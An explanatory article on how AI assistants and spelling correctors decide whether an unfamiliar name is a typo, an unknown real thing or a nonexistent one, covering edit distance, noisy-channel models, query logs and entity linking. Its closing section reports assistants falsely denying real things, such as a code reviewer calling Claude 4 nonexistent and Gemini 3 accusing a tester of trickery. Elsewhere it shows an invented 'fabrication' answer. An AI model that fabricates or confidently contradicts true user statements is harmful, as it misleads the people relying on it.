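# Typo or nonexistent thing: how AI assistants should handle names that almost match a real one

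## What can an assistant do with a name that almost matches?

Many requests to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are about a particular named thing, such as a person, place, work, product, organisation or event. People often get these names slightly wrong. Google says one in ten of its search queries contains a spelling mistake. But a name that looks wrong is sometimes right, because companies, bands and software projects keep choosing names one letter away from older ones. When an assistant doesn't recognise a name, the user may have made a mistake, or the assistant may not know about the thing they named.

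A user might ask "Who made Aviatar?" when the assistant has no record of anything by that name. It does have records of two films with similar titles. James Cameron's *Avatar* (2009) lacks the *i*, and Martin Scorsese's *The Aviator* (2004) has an *o* where the user typed an *a*. "Aviatar" is a near-miss name, meaning a typed name that matches no entity in the system's records but closely resembles the name of at least one.

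### Four situations behind the same seven letters

The user may have mistyped the name of a known thing. If the message also mentions blue-skinned aliens, only *Avatar* fits, so the stray letter hardly matters.

If the message ends after the question, the name could refer to either of two known films. Both titles differ from it by one letter, and a user could plausibly ask about the maker of either film.

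The user may also have typed exactly what they meant. AVIATAR is a platform for digital products from the aircraft-maintenance company Lufthansa Technik. The company's *AVIATAR launches Reliability Solutions* (2024) describes one of its applications, which gathers live aircraft data and maintenance records into dashboards on fleet reliability. An airline engineer who asks who made Aviatar is looking for the answer "Lufthansa Technik". If the assistant has no record of the platform, Aviatar is an unknown real thing, one that exists but that the assistant doesn't know about. Google Guide, an online tutorial on the search engine, describes a similar case. Its author searched for Mistrale, a web designer in the San Francisco Bay Area, and spelled the name correctly, but Google suggested "Mistral".

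There may also be no Aviatar. Suppose the user saw a joke poster for a film of that title that nobody ever shot. The film is a nonexistent thing, something with a plausible name that does not exist. "Who made Aviatar?" then rests on a false premise, an untrue assumption built into the question, because it assumes that Aviatar exists and that somebody made it. Correcting the spelling fixes the question if the user meant *Avatar*, but if they mean the film on the poster, a useful answer has to dispute the premise. The engineer's premise, by contrast, is true, but the assistant can't confirm it.

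Librarians met this problem long before chatbots existed. Dewdney and Michell (1996), in *Oranges and peaches*, retell the story of a student who demanded a book with that title, which the catalogue didn't list. They point out that the librarian had two main possibilities to consider: either the title was right and the library didn't hold the book, or the student had the title wrong. The title alone couldn't settle the question, since somebody might well have written a book called "Oranges and Peaches". The student's angry remark that the professor had called the book the "Bible of evolution", together with an author called "Charles somebody", showed that the student wanted *On the Origin of Species*.

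The catalogue in that story is a knowledge base, a stored list of entities with their names and facts about them. An empty search result means only that the title isn't on the list, so the book may still exist.

### Five replies

For "Who made Aviatar?", the possible replies look like this:

- Silent correction, which answers about the entity the system thinks the user meant without saying that the name has changed: "James Cameron. He wrote and directed it."
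- Stated correction, which gives the same answer and says which name the system assumed: "Assuming you mean *Avatar*, the 2009 film, James Cameron made it."
- Clarifying question, which asks before answering: "Do you mean *Avatar* or *The Aviator*?"
- Unknown-name reply, which says that the system knows of nothing by that name, with or without a suggestion: "I don't know of anything called Aviatar. There is a film called *Avatar*, if that's the one."
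- Fabrication, which is invented detail about a thing that the system does not know or that does not exist: "The Canadian studio Halvorsen Pictures released Aviatar in 2014."

The reply "James Cameron made *Avatar*" still counts as a silent correction because it never mentions the change, even though an alert reader could spot it. In an unknown-name reply, "I don't know of anything called Aviatar" is true in all four situations, while "There is no such thing as Aviatar" makes a much stronger claim, which is false because Lufthansa Technik has a product by that name.

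Search engines have used versions of these replies for years. Google (2010) announced that a search for "aiprt" would lead straight to results for "airport" when its system was highly confident. Previously, users had to click a "Did you mean" link. Google later described asking "did you mean" when it is fairly sure and switching to the corrected query when it is very sure, always with a notice and a way back to the original spelling. An assistant has more reason to give such a notice, because a two-word answer like "James Cameron" gives the engineer very little to check, whereas a user can see at a glance that a page of search results is about the wrong film.

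Which replies serve the user depends on the situation. The grid assumes that both kinds of correction settle on *Avatar*.

| Reply | Typo for *Avatar* | Either film possible | Unknown real thing | Nonexistent thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent correction | Yes | By luck | No, and the user may not notice | No, and the user may not notice |
| Stated correction | Yes | By luck, but the user can object | No, but the user can object | No, but the user can object |
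| Clarifying question | Yes, one turn late | Yes | Only if the user answers "neither" | Only if the user answers "neither" |
| Unknown-name reply | Only with a suggestion | Only if it suggests both films | Yes, as far as the assistant can | Yes |
| Fabrication | No | No | No | No |

No row has a plain "yes" in every column. Both corrections work only if the name is wrong, and the engineer's name is right. A question that offers two films works only if the answer is one of them. The unknown-name reply needs no such assumption, so it works in the two right-hand columns, but a user who just made a typo gets a remark about the assistant's knowledge instead of the director's name.

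A mixed reply comes closest to handling both cases: "I don't know of anything called Aviatar, but if you mean *Avatar*, James Cameron made it." It is honest whether or not the name is a typo, and it answers the question the user most likely meant. But the assistant still has to choose which film to name. Replying this way to every misspelling would also be absurd, since someone who types "Shakespaere" doesn't want to hear that the assistant has no record of that name.

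A search tool helps with the engineer's question, since a good result can identify a real thing the assistant didn't know about. The assistant still has to decide whether the name is a typo, because search engines apply their own spelling corrections, which can be wrong, as in the Mistrale case. If a search for "Aviatar" returns a page about *Avatar*, the assistant still doesn't know which one the user meant.

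### How the wrong letters got there

The way a name is written gives some evidence of whether it is a typo or refers to something that doesn't exist, because different kinds of mistake change a name in different ways. Kukich's 1992 survey, *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, separates typographic errors, where the writer knows the spelling but mistypes it ("teh" for "the"), from cognitive errors, where the writer has the spelling wrong ("recieve" for "receive"). Names can also be wrong because the user misremembers them or because speech-to-text software transcribes them incorrectly.

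A typing slip happens when someone hits a neighbouring key, presses two keys in the wrong order, or misses one. Google receives thousands of variants of "YouTube", including "yoitubd", in which *i* has replaced its neighbour *u* and *d* has replaced the *e* just above it. The result may be impossible to pronounce, and it is usually a one-off, since a person who knows the right spelling will probably type it correctly the next time.

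*Utilization of a Lexicon for Spelling Correction in Modern Greek* distinguishes slips, which depend on the particular keyboard, from wrong guesses at a spelling, which depend on how the language matches letters to sounds. A wrong guess generally sounds the same as the right word, or nearly so. Kukich gives "abiss" for "abyss" and "nacherly" for "naturally". Such spellings can stray further from the target than slips do, and they are especially common with names, because people fall back on sound when they write a name they don't know well, such as a researcher's name they heard on the radio. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) adds that these misspellings often follow regular patterns, such as omitted letters and sound-alike substitutions. Since writers believe the spelling is right, or have no better one, they tend to repeat it throughout a conversation.

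A slip to a neighbouring key doesn't explain "Aviatar" as a typo for either film. On a standard English keyboard, *o* and *a* are at opposite ends, and *i* isn't next to the *v* or the *a* of *Avatar*. "Aviatar" and "Aviator" can sound the same, so the letters favour a misspelling of *The Aviator*, though *Avatar* has the advantage of being the more famous film. The engineer's correctly typed "Aviatar" has the same letters as either mistake. Kukich warns that even when a mistake is certain, it is often impossible to assign it a single cause. For example, "recieve" could come from a false belief about spelling or from two keys struck in the wrong order.

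A misremembered name can be spelled nothing like the real one. Dewdney and Michell describe two ways this happens. Some people mishear the name and repeat something that sounds similar but means something else, such as "Oranges and Peaches", or "Tall Stories of Peace and War" for Tolstoy's *War and Peace*. Others once knew the name but remember only its meaning, like the reader who asked for "Animal Graveyard" and wanted Stephen King's *Pet Sematary*. Every word in these requests is spelled correctly, so a checker that looks for odd strings of letters would miss them all.

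Sometimes a misremembered name belongs to something else that is real. In 1999 George W. Bush, then governor of Texas, spoke of what he had learned about Slovakia from its foreign minister, but the man he had met was Janez Drnovšek, the prime minister of Slovenia (The Slovak Spectator, 2018). "Slovakia" exactly matches a known entity, so only the surrounding facts reveal the mix-up. When a user misremembers a name, the clues are generally in the rest of the message. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (2026), which covers searches for things whose names people can't reliably recall, lists expressions of uncertainty and false memories among the features of such queries. If a user writes "I think it was called Aviatar, something with planes", the "I think" is a sign that the name may be wrong, and "something with planes" helps identify what they meant.

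Speech-recognition errors come from software rather than the keyboard, so the user may never have seen the string that reaches the assistant. The software picks a spelling that fits the sound, and may well choose a more familiar name. Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025), in *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision*, describe a lecture on animal behaviour in which the speaker mentioned Seitz and Lorenz. One system wrote "zeitz" for Seitz and another wrote "zaitz", which look odd, but both wrote "lawrence" for Lorenz, which is harder to notice because it is a common name.

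Speech also has no capital letters. One of the dictation scripts in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) contains the phrase "post it in Notion", where Notion is an app whose name sounds the same as the ordinary word. When an engineer types "AVIATAR", the capitals give the assistant a reason to suspect a product name, but that clue is lost if the engineer asks the question aloud.

### Why the assistant can't just look the name up

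The librarian could establish that the catalogue had no *Oranges and Peaches*, but a language model, the kind of program behind today's assistants, has no equivalent step. It uses the text so far to compute the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, the model also learns about language and the world by predicting the next word over and over in a vast body of text.

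An assistant stores what it has learned about *Avatar* across a great many numerical settings, which it also uses for every other subject. These settings don't include a table of films that a program could search to find that *Aviatar* is missing. The training text doesn't supply one either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that the statements in that text aren't labeled true or false. The text also doesn't include a list of all the films that were never made.

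When a user asks "Who made Aviatar?", the model computes a likely continuation, and a maker's name usually follows a question like that. The same calculation can produce "James Cameron" or a made-up name such as "Halvorsen Pictures", with no separate step for inventing things. Developers train the model further on examples of good replies, which can make "I don't know of anything called Aviatar" a likely continuation too. The model still computes that reply the same way, without needing to search a list of names and find no match.

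## How does a spelling corrector work out which name was meant?

Unlike a language model, a traditional spelling corrector has a searchable list of known strings. When someone types a string that isn't on the list, the corrector collects similar-looking strings from the list and ranks them.

### Counting the changes

Edit distance measures how similar two strings are. It is the smallest number of single-letter changes (insertions, deletions or substitutions) that turn one into the other. "Aviatar" is one deletion away from "Avatar" and one substitution away from "Aviator". For a longer count, take "scwartegger" as an attempt at "schwarzenegger":

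1. Insert *h*: schwartegger
2. Replace *t* with *z*: schwarzegger
3. Insert *e*: schwarzeegger
4. Insert *n*: schwarzenegger

The distance is four. The right spelling is three letters longer, so reaching it takes at least three insertions, and it contains no *t*, so removing or replacing that letter takes one more edit. A program can find the minimum without trying every sequence of edits. It fills in a table of distances between longer and longer beginnings of the two strings, calculating each new entry from neighbouring entries it already has.

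Many correctors also count swapping two adjacent letters as one change, so "Einstien" is one change away from "Einstein" instead of two. But simply counting changes leaves *Avatar* and *The Aviator* tied, and it treats a common slip the same as a very unlikely one.

### The noisy-channel model

Probabilities can break such ties. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, treated a typo as a word that picks up errors in transmission. Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, explain that this assumes the typist knows which word they want and noise changes it on the way to the keyboard. Their program, CORRECT, took words that the Unix spell checker had rejected and sorted the possible corrections by probability.

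Call the typed string *w* and a candidate correction *v*. The program looks for the candidate with the highest posterior, P(*v* given *w*), which is the probability that the user meant *v* now that they have typed *w*. Bayes' rule breaks this into parts that are easier to estimate:

P(*v* given *w*) = P(*v*) × P(*w* given *v*) / P(*w*)

The typed string *w* is the same for every candidate *v*, so P(*w*) doesn't affect the ranking. The program can therefore choose the *v* that maximises **P(*v*) × P(*w* given *v*)**.

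P(*v*) is the prior, the probability that someone wants *v* before the program looks at the typed letters. P(*w* given *v*) is the error model, the probability that someone who wants *v* will type *w*. In *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) estimate both for the typo "acress". They estimate the prior by counting words in a large collection of English text, where "across" occurs 120,844 times in about 404 million words, a probability of roughly 0.0003. They estimate the error model from lists of misspellings paired with their corrections. For example, to estimate how often people type *e* for *o*, a program counts those substitutions and divides by the number of times *o* was the right letter.

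| Candidate | Supposed slip | P(*v*) | P(*w* given *v*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | *e* for *o* | 0.000299 | 0.0000093 | 2.8 billionths |
| actress | missing *t* | 0.0000231 | 0.000117 | 2.7 billionths |
| access | *r* for *c* | 0.0000916 | 0.000000209 | 0.019 billionths |

"Across" scores slightly higher than "actress" because it is about 13 times as common, while "actress" is between 12 and 13 times as likely to be mistyped as "acress". But the writer meant "actress", in the phrase "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour". A corrector can avoid this error by using a prior that depends on the surrounding words. Jurafsky and Martin estimate that "versatile actress whose" is about 200 times as probable as "versatile across whose", which is enough for the corrector to choose "actress".

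The same arithmetic works for "Aviatar". Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask about *Avatar* five times as often as *The Aviator*, but that someone who means *The Aviator* is ten times as likely to type "Aviatar". The product favours *The Aviator* by two to one. If the user also mentions blue-skinned aliens, the prior shifts towards *Avatar*, which then scores higher. Lufthansa Technik's Aviatar platform gets no score if it isn't on the list of candidates. The formula returns the best candidate on the list, however poor, unless the designer adds a "none of these" option.

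### Query logs in place of a dictionary

A dictionary is a poor starting list for correcting names. Jurafsky and Martin cite a study in which a 100,000-word Unix dictionary contained only 73% of the distinct words in a set of web queries. The missing words included "google", "xbox" and "mallorca".

Cucerzan and Brill (2004), in *Spelling correction as an iterative process*, explain why a bigger dictionary isn't enough. New names become popular every day (their examples include "shrek" and "nsync"), so the dictionary is always out of date. A bigger dictionary also makes it more likely that a typo matches a real entry, and the program can't detect such a typo by looking for unknown words. Sometimes the program has to replace dictionary words with a string that no dictionary contains, as when someone types "limp biz kit" for the band Limp Bizkit.

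Cucerzan and Brill, who worked at Microsoft Research, took their probabilities mainly from logs of search engine queries and used a dictionary of about 200,000 entries as a supplement. Query logs are full of mistakes, and a simple popularity cut-off wouldn't remove them, because the misspelled "britny spears" was a much more popular query than the correctly spelled "bayesian nets". Comparing a string with others that look like it is more informative. In one log, "albert einstein" appeared 4,834 times, the most common misspelling, "albert einstien", 525 times, and "albert einstine" 149 times. Odder versions such as "alvert einstein" appeared three times each. The right spelling tends to be the most frequent of its group, and mild misspellings tend to be more frequent than severe ones.

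That gradient lets a program reach a distant name in short steps. At each step it looks for a more probable string nearby, and then it starts again from the result. Cucerzan and Brill give this example:

- Typed: anol scwartegger
- After one pass: arnold schwartnegger
- After two: arnold schwarznegger
- After three: arnold schwarzenegger
- After four: no further change

The full correction takes six letter changes, four in the first pass and one in each of the next two. A program that allowed six changes at once would have to consider a vast number of unrelated strings. The intermediate spellings "schwartnegger" and "schwarznegger" are available only because other people had made those mistakes and they were saved in the log.

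Repeated correction can also replace a query that was already correct. "Log wood" is two letters from "dog food", which people search for more often. Cucerzan and Brill prevent this change with a rule that two adjacent words can't both change in the same pass if both are already in the vocabulary. The program would have to reach "dog food" through a query like "dog wood", and it keeps "log wood" because no such intermediate query is more probable. The rule doesn't protect unfamiliar names, which are by definition outside the vocabulary.

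To test the system, Cucerzan and Brill drew 1,044 different queries at random from a day's log and had two people judge them. Both judges considered 864 of the queries valid, and they supplied corrections for the other 180. The system agreed with the judges on 67.2% of the misspelled queries and 84.8% of the valid ones. It suggested changes to 156 misspelled queries and 131 valid ones, so nearly half of its 287 suggestions were for queries that needed no correction. The share is this high because most queries are spelled correctly, so even a moderate error rate on them produces many unneeded suggestions.

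Cucerzan and Brill argue that some of those suggestions may do little harm, such as offering "cowboy ropes" to someone who typed "cowboy robes". They deliberately put more weight on catching mistakes than on leaving valid queries alone. That is reasonable for a suggestion the user can ignore, but much less so for a silent correction.

They also tested the system with parts switched off. Without the query log, accuracy on misspelled queries fell from 67.2% to 52.8%. Treating all letter changes as equally likely lowered it only to 66.1%, so this system depended far more on its record of what people search for than on estimates of which typos are likely. Limiting it to a single pass cut accuracy on misspelled queries to 47.2% but raised accuracy on valid ones to 88.0%, so the extra passes that correct queries like "anol scwartegger" also wrongly change some valid ones.

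### When a misspelling outranks the name

A corrector that works in several steps can get stuck on an intermediate misspelling. *Improved Iterative Correction for Distant Spelling Errors* (Gubanov, Galinskaya and Baytin, 2014) describes an example from the Russian search company Yandex. The noisy-channel model changed "vobemzin", a misspelling of the drug name Wobenzym, to "vobenzin", which is also wrong.

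The table gives their scores as negative logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A lower number means a higher probability.

| Candidate | Error-model cost | Prior cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| vobenzin | 2.289 | 31.75 | 34.04 |
| wobenzym | 12.52 | 26.02 | 38.54 |

The prior favours the real name, which has the lower figure in that column. But "wobenzym" differs from the typed string in four letters and "vobenzin" in only one, and the penalty for the extra changes outweighs the real name's higher frequency. "Vobenzin" is a candidate like any other because enough people have typed it for it to appear in the query log, whereas a dictionary of drug names would have excluded it.

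Repeating the correction doesn't help if the program gets stuck at "vobenzin". Gubanov and colleagues therefore had it consider many routes at once instead of taking the best step each time. Their method gives every possible step a probability and adds up the probabilities of the routes that end at the same word. The most likely three-step route from "vobemzin" ends at "vobenzin" and has a probability of 0.074. But many other routes end at "wobenzym", and their combined probability is 0.361, the highest total for any word.

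Gubanov and colleagues tested their method on 2,542 difficult one-word queries using F1, a score that is high only when a corrector fixes most mistakes and most of its corrections are right. The new method scored 62.5, against 55.8 for the ordinary noisy-channel model. Repeating the correction, as Cucerzan and Brill had done, scored 55.9, so the earlier benefit from repetition almost disappeared. Gubanov and colleagues suspect that repetition mainly helps when a query needs words split or joined, which can't happen in a one-word test.

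On shorter, more common queries, their method tended to wrongly replace words with more popular ones. For example, it changed "grid" to "creed", apparently because so many people search for the video game *Assassin's Creed*. They could reduce such errors by tuning the program to correct less often.

### Why rare names lose

All these systems use frequency as a substitute for correctness. This works well for Einstein, but a rare name can be replaced by a similar famous one even when the user types it perfectly. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "thew", an old word for muscular strength, in the phrase "two of thew". They assume that people type the word they want correctly 95% of the time, and they put the chance of typing "thew" for "the" at only 0.000007. Yet "the" is so much more common after "two of" that it still comes out about 35 times as likely as "thew".

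That is nearly always the right choice for ordinary words, but with names it produces errors like one in Cucerzan and Brill's test, where the system changed "2002 kawasaki ninja zx6e" to "zx6r", a more popular motorcycle model. In the Mistrale case, too, a correct but obscure name is one letter away from a better-known one.

You can't tell from the log how many people meant the rare name. Suppose there were a real Albert Einstien, and 100 of the 525 searches for "albert einstien" were about him. Changing the spelling would be right for 425 of them and wrong for all 100 searches about him. An overall accuracy figure would still look good, and it wouldn't reveal that the errors all affected the same group of people. More data doesn't necessarily help. When Cucerzan and Brill went from two months of logs to three or four, their system fixed more misspellings but also wrongly corrected more valid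 queries, and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

Jurafsky and Martin note that more careful systems change a typed string only if the correction is more probable than the original by a set margin. This margin prevents some bad changes but leaves more real typos uncorrected.

### Neural correctors and language models

Older correctors score separately how likely each candidate is and how likely the slip is. A neural corrector can learn both together from pairs of misspelled and correct strings and produce the correction directly. It can also use much more context. Google used to handle a new misspelling by trying nearby letter replacements until it found a popular term. Its neural model has more than 680 million parameters (adjustable numerical settings) and uses the whole query, so it can change "average home coast" to "average home cost" even though "coast" is a real word.

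New brand names remain hard for spelling correctors because they can look like mistakes. Guo, Patki and colleagues studied this problem in Amazon shopping searches, with brands such as "playgro" and "biotanicals", in *Retrieval Augmented Spelling Correction for E-Commerce Applications* (2024). A language model scored an F1 of 64.1 on all queries but only 44.1 on those containing brands. When the researchers had the system look up similar names in the product catalogue and trained the model to use the results, the scores rose to 71.0 overall and 60.8 on brands.

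Stronger models may need less of this help. Jain (2026), in *To RAG or Not to RAG?*, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on searches from Uber's food and grocery delivery service. The model got 91.11% right without a look-up and 91.07% with a list of predicted brands. However, the comparison used a selection of past English queries and doesn't report rare brands separately. A model that doesn't need the catalogue for brands common in its training text may still need it for one that launched last week.

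Language models also change too many queries that were already correct. The clearest recent measurement on names comes from *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries* (Garg, Tandon and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,618 test queries were searches for things like artists and songs, with a mix of real and artificial misspellings and some correct spellings. The study compared SymSpell, a fast edit-distance program, with Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic language model that received instructions and catalogue entries but no special training. It also tested a compact neural corrector that the team built and trained on music titles.

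| System | Output exactly right | Correct queries left alone |
|---|---|---|
| SymSpell | 22.19% | 65.09% |
| Claude Haiku | 48.27% | 53.45% |
| Compact neural corrector | 41.09% | 88.36% |

Claude Haiku got the most queries exactly right, but it altered nearly half of those that were already correct. It also tended to expand short queries into what the user might have meant, in one case producing the name of the band Mr.Children. Garg and colleagues call such guesses semantically reasonable, but they weren't the right corrections. The compact model more often left the query unchanged. Its training data included correct titles paired with themselves, to teach it when to change nothing.

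Larger models show the same tendency. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *OneQuery*, gave 19,087 searches from the shopping site AliExpress to several models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, given instructions and a few examples, had a recall of 0.89 (the share of needed corrections it got right) and a precision of 0.78 (the share of its corrections that were right). A specialised model they had trained on shopping data had a lower recall, 0.83, but a higher precision, 0.91. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the general models' tendency to rewrite queries that are already correct.

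Telling a model to leave names alone doesn't always stop it from changing them. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), models had to modernise the spelling of English texts from 1500 to 1650 and were told not to change proper names. The best run, by GLM-5.2, got 97.98% of the words right but still changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter".

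## How can a system tell that no known thing fits the name?

A spelling corrector picks the best string on its list, even when every string is wrong. Entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right entry in a knowledge base, carries the same risk. Researchers use the label NIL when no entry is right, and they have several methods for deciding when to apply it.

### Candidates first, then a ranking

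*Neural Entity Linking* (Sevgili, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that most neural entity linkers share. A knowledge base can hold millions of entries, so the system first makes a short list of candidates. It then scores each candidate against the words around the name and picks the one with the highest score.

A system can find candidates for a name by comparing spelling, with measures such as edit distance, but this fails for nicknames. A search of Wikipedia titles for "Big Blue" finds "Big Blue Trail" and "Big Bluegrass", but not IBM, which people call Big Blue. Many systems therefore add a table of alternative names. They may also count how often links with the text "Big Blue" lead to each Wikipedia page, which gives a prior probability for each candidate.

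To rank the candidates, a neural network turns the name and its surrounding words into a list of numbers, does the same for each candidate's description, and measures how well the two lists match. If "Scott Young" appears in a football report that also mentions Wales, the Welsh footballer should score higher than the writer of the same name. Systems usually convert these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. This can hide a bad match, because if the list has only one candidate, it gets 100% however poorly it fits.

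Another Scott Young, who played cricket for the Stenhousemuir club, has no Wikipedia entry. When a report on one of his games mentions him, the system should output NIL, even though several entries have exactly the same name.

### Four ways to reject every candidate

Sevgili and colleagues list four common ways to predict NIL:

- The system returns NIL if its candidate list is empty.
- It returns NIL if the best candidate scores below a threshold.
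- It adds NIL to the list as an extra entry and ranks it with the others.
- It passes the best match to a separate classifier, a program trained to accept or reject it using clues such as its score.

Any search that tolerates misspellings will find a candidate for a near-miss name, so a system can't rely on an empty list of results to tell that no known thing fits. For example, such a search finds two films for "Aviatar".

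*USFD at KBP 2011* (Burman, Jayapal and colleagues, 2012) describes two threshold rules that the University of Sheffield tried in a 2011 entity-linking competition. The university's system used a text search engine to score the candidates. One rule accepted the top candidate if it scored above 5.9. The other accepted it if its score was more than 0.16 above the runner-up's. The team chose the thresholds using training data from the 2010 competition and tested both rules on three years of data.

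| Test data | Best score: accuracy | Best score: F1 | Gap: accuracy | Gap: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 68.01% | 68.26 | 61.91% | 59.36 |
| 2010 | 78.36% | 76.48 | 62.40% | 60.06 |
| 2011 | 72.22% | 70.64 | 52.71% | 39.68 |

In the 2011 data, 1,126 of the 2,250 names had no entry, so a program that always returned NIL would have been right about half the time, and the gap rule did only slightly better.

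A likely reason is that the gap measures how hard it is to choose between two candidates, not whether either is right. For example, *Avatar* and *The Aviator* might both get high, nearly equal scores for "Aviatar". The gap rule would then return NIL even though the user probably meant one of them. It would also accept an irrelevant entry that scored far above the next one. When two good candidates score almost equally, asking the user which one they meant makes more sense than replying that the name is unknown.

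The Sheffield team also had to group the 1,126 names missing from the knowledge base by the thing they referred to. Grouping only identical names gave 95.06% precision and 99.15% recall. When the team also grouped names one letter apart, precision fell to 92.22% and recall rose only to 99.21%. By those figures, the looser rule added about fifty wrong pairs for every right one, so a one-letter difference between these names usually meant that they referred to different things.

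### Learning to reject

Modern linkers replace the text search engine with trained neural networks, but a network trained only to choose among entries may never learn to reject them all. *Learn to Not Link* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset of 9,924 names in context to study this problem. About a third should be labelled NIL. Some of those refer to a thing that the knowledge base lacks, such as a journalist called Peter Blackburn when the entries cover only a bishop, a politician and a badminton player. Others are ordinary phrases that match a name, such as "the householder", which is the title of a novel and a film but appears in the dataset in a passage about Hindu family life.

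Their models scored each candidate from 0 to 1 and returned NIL (no match) if none reached 0.5. When the researchers removed all NIL cases from the training data, the models had no examples of rejecting every candidate, and their accuracy on NIL cases collapsed. Putting back a quarter of the ordinary-phrase examples restored accuracy to a decent level. Models that read the context and the candidate's description together gained little from more examples, while models that processed them separately kept improving.

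Good results on names with an entry don't guarantee good results on names without one. On AIDA, an older collection of news articles, the best overall model was right for 84.42% of names with an entry but only 58.53% of names without one. On the new dataset, the same design scored 86.97% and 89.19%, respectively.

That model also predicted what type of thing a name referred to, such as a person or a film. One test passage listed "Home Before Dark" among a company's films. Wikipedia had no entry for the 1997 film, but it did have one for an album with the same title. Three other models linked the name to the album, while the one that predicted types returned NIL. Predicting the type could also help with the engineer's question about Aviatar. If the message mentions maintenance records, the name probably refers to software rather than to either candidate, since both are films.

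### Adding "none of these" to the posterior

The noisy-channel formula can have a NIL entry too. The designer adds one more reading, "none of these", which covers everything missing from the knowledge base. The corrector then divides each reading's product of prior and error model by the total for all readings, which gives the posterior:

P(reading given *w*) = P(reading) × P(*w* given reading) / sum of these products for all readings

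The following example uses invented numbers. To keep it short, it leaves out *The Aviator* and assumes that the knowledge base includes Lufthansa Technik's platform.

| Reading of "Aviatar" | Prior | Chance of typing it | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Avatar*, the famous film | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 1.5% |
| AVIATAR, the obscure platform | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 98.5% |
| None of these | 0.25 | 0.00001 | 0.0000025 | 0.005% |

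The film's prior is 14 times the platform's, but people who mean the platform nearly always type exactly this string, and people who mean the film rarely do. The platform would still be the more likely meaning even if the film's prior were 900 times the platform's.

If the platform is missing from the knowledge base, only two products remain, 0.0007 and 0.0000025, and the film's share of the total rises from 1.5% to 99.6%, even though the user and the typed letters are the same. A rule that required 95% confidence before correcting a name would allow this correction.

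The "none of these" reading is now the correct one, since it covers the platform, but it is less probable than the film. Its probability is spread over every name that an unlisted thing might have, which leaves very little for any particular name. To be as probable as the film, it would need to give "Aviatar" a probability of 0.0028, or about one in every 360 questions about unlisted things. A designer who has never heard of the platform has no reason to assume that this exact name is so common.

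The extra reading, "none of these", works better when the typed name is far from anything known. If someone who meant the film *Avatar* would type that name only once in ten million times, "none of these" would have a probability of about 97%. Context can have a similar effect. If the engineer's message mentions a maintenance hangar, and those words are a thousand times more likely in a question about some unlisted thing than in one about *Avatar*, the probability of "none of these" rises from 0.4% to about 78%. But when the system has only a bare name one letter away from a famous one, the famous one is more probable, and the system has no way to notice that an entry is missing.

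### Missing from the records

A linker can be right to return NIL (no match) for something that exists. Heist and Paulheim (2023), in *NASTyLinker*, found four different things called James Lake in Wikipedia's lists: a lake in Ontario, a lake in Montana, a musician and a soap-opera character. Only the Ontario lake had its own page, so a linker that relied on Wikipedia's pages would be right to return NIL for the Montana lake.

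They tested their own linker on a dataset called NILK, which shows the same thing on a much larger scale. Its creators treated everything in the public database Wikidata up to 2017 as known, and everything added between 2017 and 2021 as NIL. The training portion alone has 282,210 of these NIL entities, which were missing from the older records but later got entries.

A language model's records are similarly limited, because its training text stops at a knowledge cutoff date and its knowledge can become sparse well before then. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a test in which models had to name the latest title-holders in recurring events. Models without further training on example replies never declined to answer. They gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of prompts, a real but older answer for 81%, and an invalid name, one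 that had not held the title, for 15%. After training on example replies, models declined 54% of the time and gave invalid names only 5% of the time.

A model's denial isn't a reliable guide to what it has learned either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing of any events from November 2023 onward. When the prompt included a hint about the model's cutoff, it gave information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15, 2023, which had been announced only a week before.

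### Real things that assistants have denied

Because of gaps like these, assistants have said that real things don't exist. In June 2025 a programmer using the code editor Cursor replaced the name of an Anthropic model with that of a newer one, "claude-sonnet-4-20250514". Cursor's automatic code reviewer flagged the new name as invalid and added that "Claude 4" did not exist. Both claims were false. In a complaint titled *FALSE BUG*, the programmer guessed that the reviewer ran on an older model and didn't receive the current date. In *Model Discrepancy*, another post on Cursor's forum, a user quotes an assistant that said there was no Claude Sonnet 4 "as far as I know", even though its instructions identified it as that model. Assistants are especially prone to this mistake with new versions of a product, because the new names closely resemble the old ones.

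Assistants can also treat real events as nonexistent. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen". Perplexity, an AI search service, said that credible reporting didn't support the premise and suggested that any such claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant got the news right.

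Wired attributed the errors to knowledge cutoffs. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, disputes that. When the centre asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. The centre reasons that OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault was more probably in the software that decides when to search. Perplexity explained its own error differently, saying its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and given it fewer resources.

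The fact-checking organisation Full Fact recorded another denial in 2026, when it asked xAI's assistant Grok about a claim concerning Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Grok's second answer corrected an error in its first but added that Mamdani was not the mayor. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3, in an early test without internet access, refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused the tester of trickery. The model accepted the date once it had live information.

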